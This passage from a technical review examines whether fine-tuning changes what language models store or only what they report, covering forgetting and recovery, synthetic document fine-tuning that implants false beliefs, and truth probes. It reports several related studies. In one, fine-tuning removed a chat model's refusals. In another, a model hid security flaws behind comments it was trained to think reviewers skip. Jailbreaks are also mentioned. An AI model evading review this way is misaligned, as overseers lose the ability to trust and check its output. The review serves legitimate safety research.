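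The same paper reports a similar effect in a released assistant. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, it refused none of them. Training on refusals to ten other harmful requests brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of storage than the biography results, because the ten refusals are examples of the behaviour being tested. Training a model with no earlier safety training on the same ten refusals would show how much it could learn from them alone.

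### Freezing the lowest layers

Zheng and colleagues explain the collapse by comparing how the weights changed at each stage. The first 150 steps of training on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question-and-answer training had. Later steps changed them in very different directions, particularly in the lowest layers. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning first undid the old connection between knowledge and answers, then built a new one that didn't fit the old facts.

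Their remedy is to freeze the lowest layers, including the input embeddings, which turn each token into numbers. They support it with a simplified linear network, in which the bound on how far the output can shift grows with the number of layers that change. The table shows the results on the biographies.

| Method | Old questions correct | New questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
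| Best existing method without stored old data | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing seven layers, stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing quadrupled accuracy on the old questions but still left more than half of the answers wrong. Accuracy in the recovery test reached 96% even after ordinary fine-tuning, so the frozen model could probably have answered many of the questions it got wrong. Replaying half of the old data also fell short of 96%, possibly because the model retrained in the recovery test no longer had to do well on the new people.

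Freezing layers didn't help in every setting. When Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on eight instruction tasks one after another, freezing three layers raised its average score from 47.4 to 53.2. When they edited thousands of facts in the same model in succession, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%, while freezing one layer after the first batch raised it to 70.9%.

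### Old facts that return during training on new ones

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that forgotten facts can return without any training on the old task. They pretrained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, they randomly split the possible answers in half, giving group A answers from one half and group B answers from the other. They then fine-tuned the model only on 500 new people.

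When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly. When all the answers came from group B's half, recall of group B barely changed at first, but recall of group A collapsed, recovered, and then eroded (to 53% by step 30, then 93%, then 75%, in a version of the model with feed-forward layers). Nothing in the training data could have retaught the facts about group A, so the model must have stored them throughout the collapse.

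The collapse was deeper in their main model, which has only attention layers. At its lowest point, it recalled 12% of the group A facts. But for 86% of the group A facts, it still scored the correct answer highest among the answers in group A's own half. Each half held roughly 60 to 110 possible answers, so a random pick from that half would have been correct less than 2% of the time. For most of the facts, the model was wrong only because it scored an answer from the other half higher.

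Changing the learning rate or the batch size shifted the start of the recovery to anywhere between step 34 and step 100, but by then the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts. With only 125 new people, the collapse was shallower, and the model had learned 89% of the new facts before the old ones began to return.

### Why the old facts disappear together

To explain this pattern, Palit and colleagues use an associative memory much like the memory model of Kaplan and colleagues, but with two matrices and a normalisation step. They represent the subject of fact $i$, meaning a person and the attribute in question, by the key

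$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is a direction that all keys share, for example because every question about a hometown has similar wording. The direction $e_i$ is random and specific to the fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the key is shared. The network computes

$$h_i = W_1 k_i,\qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{RMS}(h_i)\big).$$

The first matrix, $W_1$, turns the key into a hidden state, $h_i$. RMS normalisation then rescales this state to a fixed length. The second matrix, $W_2$, turns the result into a score for each answer, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

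The full pattern, a sudden collapse followed by recovery, requires three conditions: keys with a shared part, new answers concentrated in one half of the vocabulary, and normalisation. Palit and colleagues removed each in turn. Reducing the sharing between keys led to gradual forgetting instead of a sudden collapse, as did drawing the new answers from the whole vocabulary. Without normalisation, the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

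The collapse follows from the way gradient descent changes $W_1$. Each new fact pushes every hidden state in a direction that would reduce the new fact's own error, and the strength of the push depends on the overlap between the two keys. In a network with many dimensions, the random parts barely overlap, so the overlap is about $\alpha$ for every pair. An old state $h_a$ therefore moves at the rate

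$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the new facts' losses with respect to their hidden states. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move together. Before fine-tuning, the network's predictions for the new keys are spread over both halves of the vocabulary. All the correct answers lie in one half, so the common shift favours that half and hides the facts whose answers lie in the other.

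Normalisation explains why the facts return. Suppose the part of a hidden state that is specific to one fact has length $\sigma$, and the common shift has length $s$. Rescaling the whole state to length 1 leaves the specific part with length $\sigma/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. If $\sigma = 1$, this falls from 1 to about 0.32 as $s$ grows from 0 to 3. Early in fine-tuning, the specific parts of the new facts point to wrong answers, so shrinking them reduces the loss and training increases $s$. Once they point to the right answers, shrinking them increases the loss, and training reduces $s$ again. With some simplifying assumptions, Palit and colleagues derive

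$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the hidden state. $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how strongly the shared direction favours the new facts' correct answers over the network's current predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the specific parts. The shared direction can favour one half of the vocabulary but can't pick out the right answer within it, so $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ soon falls close to zero. After that, the shift grows while $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative and shrinks once it becomes positive. Without normalisation, the equation becomes $\dot s = \alpha\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, which has no term to pull the shift back.

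The slow erosion comes from the random parts of the keys, which overlap a little by chance. Each new fact therefore also moves each old state slightly in its own way, much like the interference between similar place names. No term in the equations reverses these movements, so they accumulate as long as the network makes errors on the new facts. When the network got a group A fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact.

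Preventing the collapse does not prevent the erosion. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared part from every update to $W_1$ during fine-tuning, the collapse disappeared, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Replay also reduced the collapse more than the erosion. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

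The transformers showed the same split between a common shift and separate drifts. For each attribute, the researchers calculated the average change in each answer's score since the start of fine-tuning, across all the old facts, and subtracted it. In the model with feed-forward layers, this raised recall at its lowest point from 53% to 99%. The correction is the same for every person, so it contains no information about which answer belongs to whom. The recovery is therefore good evidence that the collapse was a change in what the model reported rather than what it knew. A reporter reading the model's scores would need to learn only one set of corrections for each kind of question.

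### Removing one direction from each weight update

Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a released base model with about a billion parameters. For the old facts, they used 422 questions from CounterFact, a dataset of facts about real people, places and products. The model answered 87% of them correctly before fine-tuning. In separate runs, they fine-tuned it on facts about invented people, with randomly chosen employers, birth cities, nationalities and languages, and about real products whose manufacturers it didn't know. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old answer.

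The facts about invented people produced a collapse and a partial recovery, followed by erosion. The facts about real products produced a decline that continued even after the model had learned all the new facts. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a subject's name suggests the answer. A car model's name suggests a carmaker, while an invented person's name gives no clue to their employer. The shared direction therefore keeps helping the model choose manufacturers, and training creates no pressure to remove it. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

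A real model has no single set of hidden states to correct, because the old questions come in many forms. The researchers therefore edited the weights. The change in a weight matrix since the start of fine-tuning, $\Delta W = W(t) - W(0)$, can be written as a sum of simple matrices, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2v_2^\top + \cdots$$

Each term responds to a single input direction, $v_j$, and produces output along a single direction, $u_j$. Its size is $\sigma_j$, which is unrelated to the earlier $\sigma$. If the new facts all change the weights in the same way, the first term should contain most of that shared change. Palit and colleagues subtracted this term from each of the 112 matrices in the transformer's layers. This term made up about 15% of the squared size of a typical update.

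| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, as trained | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Subtracting a random direction of the same size made no difference to recall of the old facts. The original edit even restored many of the facts the model had lost while learning about real products, so that steady decline was also largely reversible.

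However, the edit undoes part of the fine-tuning, and undoing all of it would bring back every old fact without showing anything about storage. This is a real concern because the table shows that the edit also loses new facts. Palit and colleagues therefore compared models that knew equal shares of the new facts. For the real products, an edited model that knew 34% of the new facts recalled 88% of the old ones, compared with 73% for an unedited model. When both knew 66% of the new facts, the figures were 79% and 72%. The edit therefore does more than reverse the fine-tuning, but its full effect overstates how much the fine-tuned model could have recalled without losing new facts. To use the edit, a developer would also have to keep a copy of the original weights.

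### Apparently new facts that the model already stored

Fine-tuning can also make stored facts easier to recall. In the first 25 to 30 steps, before the collapse, OLMo's recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%, although none of them were in the training data. The model had initially answered 54 of the 422 questions wrongly. For 47 of those, it already scored the correct answer above every other possible answer but continued with words that weren't an answer. All the newly correct answers were to these 47 questions. The model had evidently learned from the training documents to give an answer at that point in the sentence.

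In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) studied the same effect in facts that fine-tuning was meant to teach. They used a low-rank adapter to train the released assistant Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 identifiers from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of medical signs and symptoms. Ataxia, for example, has the identifier HP:0001251. Before training, the model got 2.8% of the identifiers right when it always chose the most likely token. They also sampled 50 answers for each term and counted an identifier as latent knowledge if it appeared at least once.

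The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn the identifiers it already partly stored (latent facts) and 11.4 epochs to learn the others. It learned fastest, in about one epoch on average, where at least a tenth of the sampled answers had been correct. The rate of learning was still about 2.7 times as high for latent facts after adjusting for how often the terms and identifiers appeared in medical literature and annotations. This ratio changed from epoch to epoch, so 2.7 is an average over training.

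Some of the apparent learning was therefore probably easier access to old knowledge. A test on identifiers outside the training set gives more direct evidence. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a similar list for the functions of genes, and withheld another 400. Of the 379 withheld identifiers that the model initially got wrong, 22 became correct at some point during 20 epochs. Latent knowledge was by far the strongest predictor of which ones became correct. The model had probably stored most of these 22 before fine-tuning, since it wasn't trained on them, though it may have worked out a few if related terms have neighbouring numbers.

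The measure of latent knowledge is fairly convincing because the Gene Ontology has 39,354 terms, which makes a correct guess rare. If the model had picked identifiers uniformly at random, 50 attempts at each of the 379 terms would have produced about half a correct answer in total, yet latent knowledge was found for 40 of them. A model that picked common identifiers more often would get more correct answers by luck, but would be unlikely to get that many.

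Researchers who count a fact as new because the model can't produce it may mistake easier recall of a stored fact for learning, even if they question the model as many times as in SLiCK. Withholding some facts from training, as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did, helps to tell the two apart.

The same training also made the model worse at recalling some identifiers it had known. Of the 43 Gene Ontology identifiers it initially got right, it got 24 wrong at one or more of the 20 checkpoints, mostly ones that were absent from the training data. This doesn't show that the model no longer stored them, because a single wrong answer was enough to count as a loss and the researchers didn't try to recover them.

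### What recovery and failed recovery can show

If a fact comes back after training that couldn't have supplied it, the model had stored it all along. But Christiano and colleagues' signs of knowledge require the model to use the fact in its predictions, and it may not have been doing so. Palit and colleagues tested their small transformers on sentences like those from pretraining, not in a separate question format, so at the lowest point of the collapse the models were failing at prediction itself. A direct translator that reported only the facts a model was using at that moment might have missed facts that were still in its weights.

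A failed recovery proves less than a successful one, since a different kind of retraining might have worked. The retraining can also do damage of its own, for example by producing a new common shift if its answers are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary. The slow erosion that Palit and colleagues describe may not be complete loss either. After 500 steps, the correct answer no longer ranked first within its half for 17% of the group A facts, but it might still have ranked second out of 60 or more, which a sensitive probe could detect.

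Results from experiments with invented people carry over to pretrained models only in part. The small models learned isolated facts through a few sentence patterns. Ordinary text usually presents a fact in many forms, and a model trained on it can often infer the fact from others. This might give the model more ways to recall the fact, or give fine-tuning more ways to disturb it. Palit and colleagues say that their associative memory is deliberately extreme, and they expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on real data, though the collapse may be more general. OLMo is the only pretrained model in which they tested this.

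Training a reporter could easily resemble the case in which OLMo did not recover by itself. The questions often share features that help predict the answers, as product names do, and most questions may have the same few answers. If nearly all the easy SmartVault examples have the answer "the diamond is safe", training could shift the model towards that answer even on questions where it has stored evidence of tampering. Judging by the biography experiments, a more balanced set of answers should reduce this shared shift, although the slower loss of individual facts would continue.

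## Experiments that implant false beliefs by fine-tuning

Some researchers choose a falsehood in advance and fine-tune a model until it seems to believe it. They know which belief should change and can check how far the change reaches. This makes their experiments a more direct test of whether fine-tuning can change knowledge than cases where a model forgets old facts as a side effect of learning new ones.

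### What should follow from a changed belief

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) proposed criteria for judging such a change. If an update teaches a model that vipers are vertebrates, the model should give that answer however the question is worded, and accept what follows from it, such as that a viper has a brain. Its answers to logically independent questions should stay the same, whether they are about vipers (are they venomous?) or something unrelated (is Chile a country?). Its accuracy on everything else shouldn't fall either.

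The researchers applied these criteria to models with about 100 million parameters, which did poorly even before any update. The models gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5% of the time on one dataset and 25.8% on another. A model that labels "vipers have brains" as false should also label "vipers are vertebrates" as false, but the models made this kind of inference only 16.5% of the time.

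Most of the updates corrected wrong answers. On Wikidata questions about people, ordinary gradient descent on a single question fixed the answer 98% of the time, and the model then gave the same new answer to 69% of the reworded versions. But only 41% of its answers to independent questions about the same person stayed the same, and only 6% did after ten updates in a row. For example, an update about someone's awards could change the model's answer about where they studied. Many of these changes probably replaced one wrong answer with another, since on a second dataset about 96% of correct answers stayed the same after an update, compared with 75% of wrong ones.

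A model could meet all these criteria by consistently reporting a falsehood it doesn't believe, but one that fails them has probably learned little more than to give a new reply.

### Documents from a false world

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that makes a falsehood affect a much wider range of a model's answers. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) imitates pretraining by training the model on thousands of varied documents that contain the falsehood, instead of training it repeatedly on one question.

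The researchers first write a "universe context", a detailed account of a world in which the falsehood is true. In one world, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F and put frozen butter in the batter. The researchers reduce each universe context to a list of key facts. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, plans specific documents of each kind, writes several versions of each, and revises them. The researchers then fine-tune the target model on these documents as if they were more pretraining text.

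The documents have to agree with one another. Revising the drafts seemed to help enormously at first, but Wang and colleagues later found that they had forgotten to give the universe context to the model writing the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted that context. Once they fixed this, revision helped only modestly.

The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually 40,000 documents, and 12 falsehoods. Four falsehoods were about events after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its pretraining data ends), four were about earlier events, and four were egregiously false. Three of the tests used multiple-choice or open-ended questions about the subject. In the hardest test, the model was shown both the true and the false account and had to reason about which was more likely.

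The fine-tuned models usually sided with the falsehood in the first three tests. In the hardest test, they did so less often for groups of more implausible falsehoods. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the model used the cube law to solve a physics problem, but when shown both accounts, it identified the square law as the real one. Its knowledge of the real law had evidently survived, so the wrong solution was at least partly a change in what the model reported.

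### Comparison with prompting and direct editing

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran harder tests of SDF, using 24 falsehoods and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They usually implanted one falsehood at a time by training a low-rank adapter on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web documents. The synthetic documents were about 500 tokens each, for a total of about 20 million tokens on a single subject.

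The researchers compared SDF with two methods that need less compute. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that argued for the falsehood, and the researchers used the most convincing one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that a given subject leads to a different answer. AlphaEdit works on simple sentences, so they split each universe context into many short claims.

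The first comparison used tasks that depended on the falsehood without mentioning it. For the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both the prompted models and the SDF models generally treated the falsehood as true, though less so when it was egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one consequence of a falsehood without the rest.

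SDF succeeded, whereas Tian and Rizoiu's models, which were trained on plain false statements about capitals, mostly chose the true capital in the card game. The documents probably explain some of the difference, because a universe context includes implications of the falsehood as well as the falsehood itself. A model may have read some of the consequences it was tested on. That is less likely for more distant consequences, such as when a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars.

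Slocum and colleagues also found that models generalised better when trained on varied documents than on paraphrases of the universe context. Wang and colleagues had found that paraphrases did almost as well, but they measured whether the model preferred the false account when shown both it and the true one. Variety may matter more for getting a model to use a false claim than for getting it to endorse the claim.

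### Challenge and self-scrutiny

Prompting did much worse when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, the instructions told the model that its developers had just fine-tuned it on something false, and that it should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the falsehood. In a third, a second model argued against the falsehood for four turns.

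The prompted models often abandoned the falsehood, while the SDF models usually kept it. Some SDF models even tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the universe context. The table shows how the SDF results depended on the kind of falsehood. Its last column reports a separate probe experiment on a smaller model.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | When challenged | Could a specially trained probe detect it? |
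|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept | No |
| Event before the cutoff | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly kept | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly kept | Yes |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned | Yes |

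More reasoning didn't help the model reject implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues implanted six in Qwen3-32B, which can reason before it answers, and told it to check for contradictions. Its belief in them hardly changed with up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. The researchers note that reasoning training may not reward a model for questioning its own beliefs.

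Across several model families with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, belief in the implanted falsehoods stayed level or rose with model size. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted success better than size did, and explained about 60% of the variation between falsehoods on most measures.

Fine-tuning implants plausible falsehoods most easily. This is a problem for training a reporter, because people who label answers tend to make plausible mistakes and rarely make ones as glaring as an inverse cube law of gravity.

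### Looking for the original belief

A model that defends a falsehood in debate might still represent it internally as false. Wang and colleagues tested this with a truth probe. They recorded Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations on 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish, averaged each group, and took the difference,

$$d = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}},$$

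as the direction that separates truth from falsehood. The probe also worked on simple statements about cities and the sizes of numbers, with an average accuracy of 95%. When they applied it to the implanted subjects, it tended to classify the false statements as true and the true ones as false.

Slocum and colleagues got a similar result with a probe trained on general knowledge questions, but the result held equally for the prompted models, which abandoned their falsehoods under pressure. An ordinary truth probe classifying a falsehood as true is therefore weak evidence that the model believes it. The probe may be detecting whether the model is treating a statement as true in the current context.

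To build a stricter probe, they then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model and included 20 more facts that they did not implant. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The implanted true facts made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising which facts came from synthetic documents. The probe still detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five events before it.

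The events after the cutoff provide little evidence about changing beliefs, because the model had no knowledge of the real events to replace. The three earlier events are the best evidence here that fine-tuning replaced an old belief, but even they show only that this kind of linear probe found no trace of the truth.

If a probe detects a falsehood, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it either. Slocum and colleagues found that the strict probe relied on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does. So the probe may have detected the documents' style rather than whether the model believes their contents.

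Wang and colleagues also tried other ways to recover the original answer. They fine-tuned the misled models on mathematical reasoning, which didn't weaken the implanted beliefs. They also taught a model false information about several dangerous topics, then used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past its refusals. The model almost always gave the false information instead of what it had known before. Neither test shows that the old knowledge was gone, since training on mathematics puts little pressure on a model to recover facts about another subject. Wang and colleagues suggest a stricter test: fine-tune the model to distinguish its implanted beliefs from its true ones, and see whether it still can't.

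### A belief or only a role?

These models may have learned to play someone who believes the falsehood, or to continue a story in which it is true. Language models learn from fiction and from authors who disagree, so they must be able to write as if a premise were true without relying on it elsewhere. If so, SDF changes only what the model reports, and the model keeps its original knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues tested one version of this objection by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a falsehood was true. It kept up the pretence well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The SDF models usually withstood scrutiny, so they weren't behaving like a model told to pretend.

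The researchers also trained models to pretend. They wrote conversations in which the assistant repeated the falsehood, and began each with a statement that the account was false and an instruction to treat it as true. When they removed this text after training, the model no longer asserted the falsehood. Warnings alone had a much weaker effect. When each synthetic document began with a statement that its purpose was to make language models believe something false, only the egregious falsehoods became harder to implant.

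Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend directs the training into a role-playing part of the model, leaving its beliefs alone. A simpler account is that the model learned to repeat the falsehood only when the instructions were present, much as Mallen and colleagues' models learned to make errors only for Bob. Either way, the result shows that a role tied to an instruction can disappear when the instruction does, but it doesn't rule out a role that the model plays all the time. The instruction to pretend blocked belief completely only in conversations. In documents, it blocked belief in the egregious falsehoods and weakened belief in the others.

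Wang and colleagues describe a model that acted on a false claim even though it usually rejected the claim when asked to compare it with the truth. They trained the model on documents claiming that human reviewers ignore any code that follows a certain kind of comment, then instructed it to hide security flaws in its code. The model sometimes added such comments, although it nearly always rejected the claim when shown both the true and false accounts. Putting the claim in the system prompt had a similar effect. This behavior would count as belief on a test of indirect use.

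*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) was a follow-up that looked inside the model in a different way. It trained a single model to treat whatever appears in a special tag in its prompt as true. The main version, based on Qwen3-8B, trained on documents about 1,025 facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tag. Sutradhar and Roger tested it on falsehoods it had never encountered and compared it with 25 ordinary SDF models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one falsehood.

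A response counted as belief only if it used the falsehood without naming the prompt as its source. The original model almost never passed, because when it went along with the tag, it said where the information came from. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the model trained on tags came close to the SDF models, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. But it dropped the falsehood more often than they did when a user insisted that reliable sources contradicted it.

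Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief with a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state makes more likely later, whether or not the model says them. They measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words appeared strongly when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, and when an SDF model processed a falsehood it hadn't trained on. They were weak when an SDF model processed its own implanted falsehood, and just as weak in the model trained on tags.

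The researchers had fitted the lens to the original model, so in principle it could misread a model whose representations had since changed. But it still detected falsehoods that the SDF models hadn't been trained on, so fine-tuning hadn't simply disabled it. The lens showed no difference between the two kinds of fine-tuned model, while the challenges did, and this is harder to explain. A model might yield to an insistent user for reasons unrelated to hidden disbelief, or the lens might miss doubts that only a challenge brings out.

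Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to penalise their model for mentioning the tag. Its scores rose on several tests, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop naming its source, which would change what it reports without making it believe the falsehood any more than before.

The role objection seems largely right about the egregious falsehoods, since the models often reverted to the truth under scrutiny and the strict probe could detect the falsehoods. It is weaker for plausible falsehoods that the models maintained under scrutiny and the probe couldn't detect. By Christiano and colleagues' signs of knowledge, the version of a fact that the model uses to predict ordinary text would matter most. These experiments mostly involved questioning models as assistants, so they can't rule out that a model is playing a role whenever it answers as an assistant.

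### Effects on other beliefs

SDF doesn't fully meet the requirement that unrelated beliefs stay unchanged. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained only on synthetic documents brought up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. One model had learned that an ALS drug had passed its review unanimously. When asked how regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases in general, it gave that drug as an example.

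The researchers reduced how often the model brought up the subject by mixing in ordinary web text and beginning every synthetic document with a fixed marker that the model didn't have to predict. The model could then learn to bring up the subject mainly after the marker and still learn the falsehood. It continued to mention the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

Sutradhar and Roger found a broader effect in their SDF models. Using a test from earlier work, they asked whether various things were real or fictional, and measured the probability $p(e)$ that the model gave to "real" for each thing $e$. They defined its sense of reality as

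$$\frac{1}{24}\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{real}}p(e)\;-\;\frac{1}{24}\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{fictional}}p(e),$$

which is 1 if the model separates the two groups perfectly and 0 if it doesn't separate them at all. Ordinary SDF reduced this separation, while the model trained on tags kept most of it. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within the margin of error, so those tests would have missed the change. The measure depends on the model's answers, however, so the models may still have represented the difference internally.

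### From deliberate implantation to ordinary training

SDF shows what fine-tuning can do when someone designs it to change a belief. Ordinary assistant training rarely contains tens of thousands of documents that agree on one falsehood, and it usually includes many correct answers, so these experiments don't show how often ordinary training changes beliefs by accident.

Fine-tuning on conversations can also implant false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained models on synthetic conversations in which the assistant gave the false information. This worked as well as training on documents when the models learned to predict both sides of the conversation, but less well when they learned to predict only the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice. For the more plausible falsehoods, the researchers could use far fewer distinct documents without weakening the belief, provided that the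 model saw them repeatedly.

Limiting the size of the update doesn't prevent implantation either. An adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, implanted beliefs poorly after one pass through the documents but strongly after ten. Developers who train a reporter with a small adapter on many passes through the same questions could therefore change what the model believes, especially if the labellers all make the same plausible mistake.

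## Comparisons of base models with their assistant versions

Developers of open models often release a base model together with the assistant they trained from it. Comparing the two shows what ordinary assistant training does when no researcher has chosen which facts to teach or falsehoods to implant. But outsiders don't control the training, so they can find differences between the two models more easily than they can explain them.

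### Asking without instructions

Base models and assistants respond differently to instructions, which makes it hard to compare their knowledge fairly. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (2025, first released in 2024), Wu, Khan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by leaving instructions out. Their prompts are plain lists, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". To continue this list with 1879, a model has to infer from the examples that the numbers are birth years and then recall Einstein's.

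They gave the model 50 examples of each kind of fact. They then compared the probabilities it gave to 100 possible answers, so guessing at random would succeed 1% of the time. In a separate test with a list of 200 Nobel laureates, they replaced 40 entries with invented people, which hardly affected the model's predictions for the rest. Giving 40 real laureates the wrong birth years made those predictions much worse. The method therefore still works when the list includes examples the model doesn't know, but it works much less well when the list includes false facts about real people.

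The lists also drew out more knowledge than prompts written by people. Across four base models, the models answered correctly 61% of the time with the lists and 45% with the prompts. When the models only had to rank the 100 options, the gap shrank from 16 points to 7 (78% against 71%), so much of the advantage came from showing the model what an answer should look like.

Wu and colleagues reported scores for 13 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, and the fine-tuned model scored lower in 12 of them. The table shows five of these pairs.

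| Base model | Fine-tuned version | Base accuracy | Fine-tuned accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Vicuna | 69.9% | 69.3% | 77.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 Chat | 84.6% | 73.9% | 81.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Instruct | 79.3% | 63.9% | 79.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Nous Hermes 2 (supervised only) | 83.2% | 83.5% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma Instruct | 74.9% | 51.1% | 55.7% |

The overlap is the share of one model's known facts that the other also knows. The figures make more sense as the share of the base model's facts that the fine-tuned model still got right. The study instead treats them as the share of the fine-tuned model's facts that the base model already had, and concludes that most of what the fine-tuned models know came from pretraining. The Gemma figure is too low for that reading, because the base Gemma answered 74.9% of all the questions correctly and so should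 know about 75% of the fine-tuned model's facts even if the two models' knowledge were unrelated.

The conclusion still holds after this correction. Together, the overlaps and accuracies suggest that the base models could already supply roughly 79–98% of what their fine-tuned versions answered correctly. On the corrected reading, however, the fine-tuned Gemma missed about 44% of the facts its base model could supply.

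The assistant may still have those facts, because the test may suit the base model better. A base model learns to continue text such as an unlabelled list of names and dates, whereas an assistant has since learned to hold conversations. The test also measures a narrow kind of knowledge. As the researchers point out, a model that completes "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" has matched the pattern, but it may not connect that pattern with the word "capital" or be able to say where the German parliament sits.

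### When losses and gains cancel

Vicuna scored almost the same as the Llama model it came from, but it missed about 22% of the questions that Llama answered correctly, or roughly 15% of all the questions. It must therefore have gained nearly as many correct answers on other questions. Average scores don't show these changes. If a base model and its assistant each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, they may have the same 700 right, or the assistant may have lost 100 correct answers and gained 100 others.

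Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted such changes question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They compared nearly 30 models with the versions they were trained from, using 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. If $F$ is the share of questions that went from right to wrong and $G$ the share that went from wrong to right, then

$$\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before} = G - F.$$

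The table gives their totals for some newer pairs, corrected for guessing. The last two rows show models trained to reason at length before answering.

| Base model | Trained version | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Instruct | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instruct | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruct | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruct | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct | 10.8% | 11.4% |
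| Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | QwQ | 5.4% | 10.3% |

Llama's accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, but more than a fifth of its answers changed between right and wrong. The larger Qwen models lost somewhat less than the smaller ones. Losses were also small when an existing assistant received a little extra training in reasoning. Three such versions of the 32B Qwen assistant lost 2.6–3.9% and gained about 6%.

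### Lucky guesses

Some of these changes are luck, because a model that guesses twice may be right once and wrong once. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random from the $k$ options. They estimate the losses due to chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),$$

where $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training. The first factor is the share of questions the model first got right by luck, and the second is the share it later got wrong. They subtract this from the observed losses, and the same amount from the gains.

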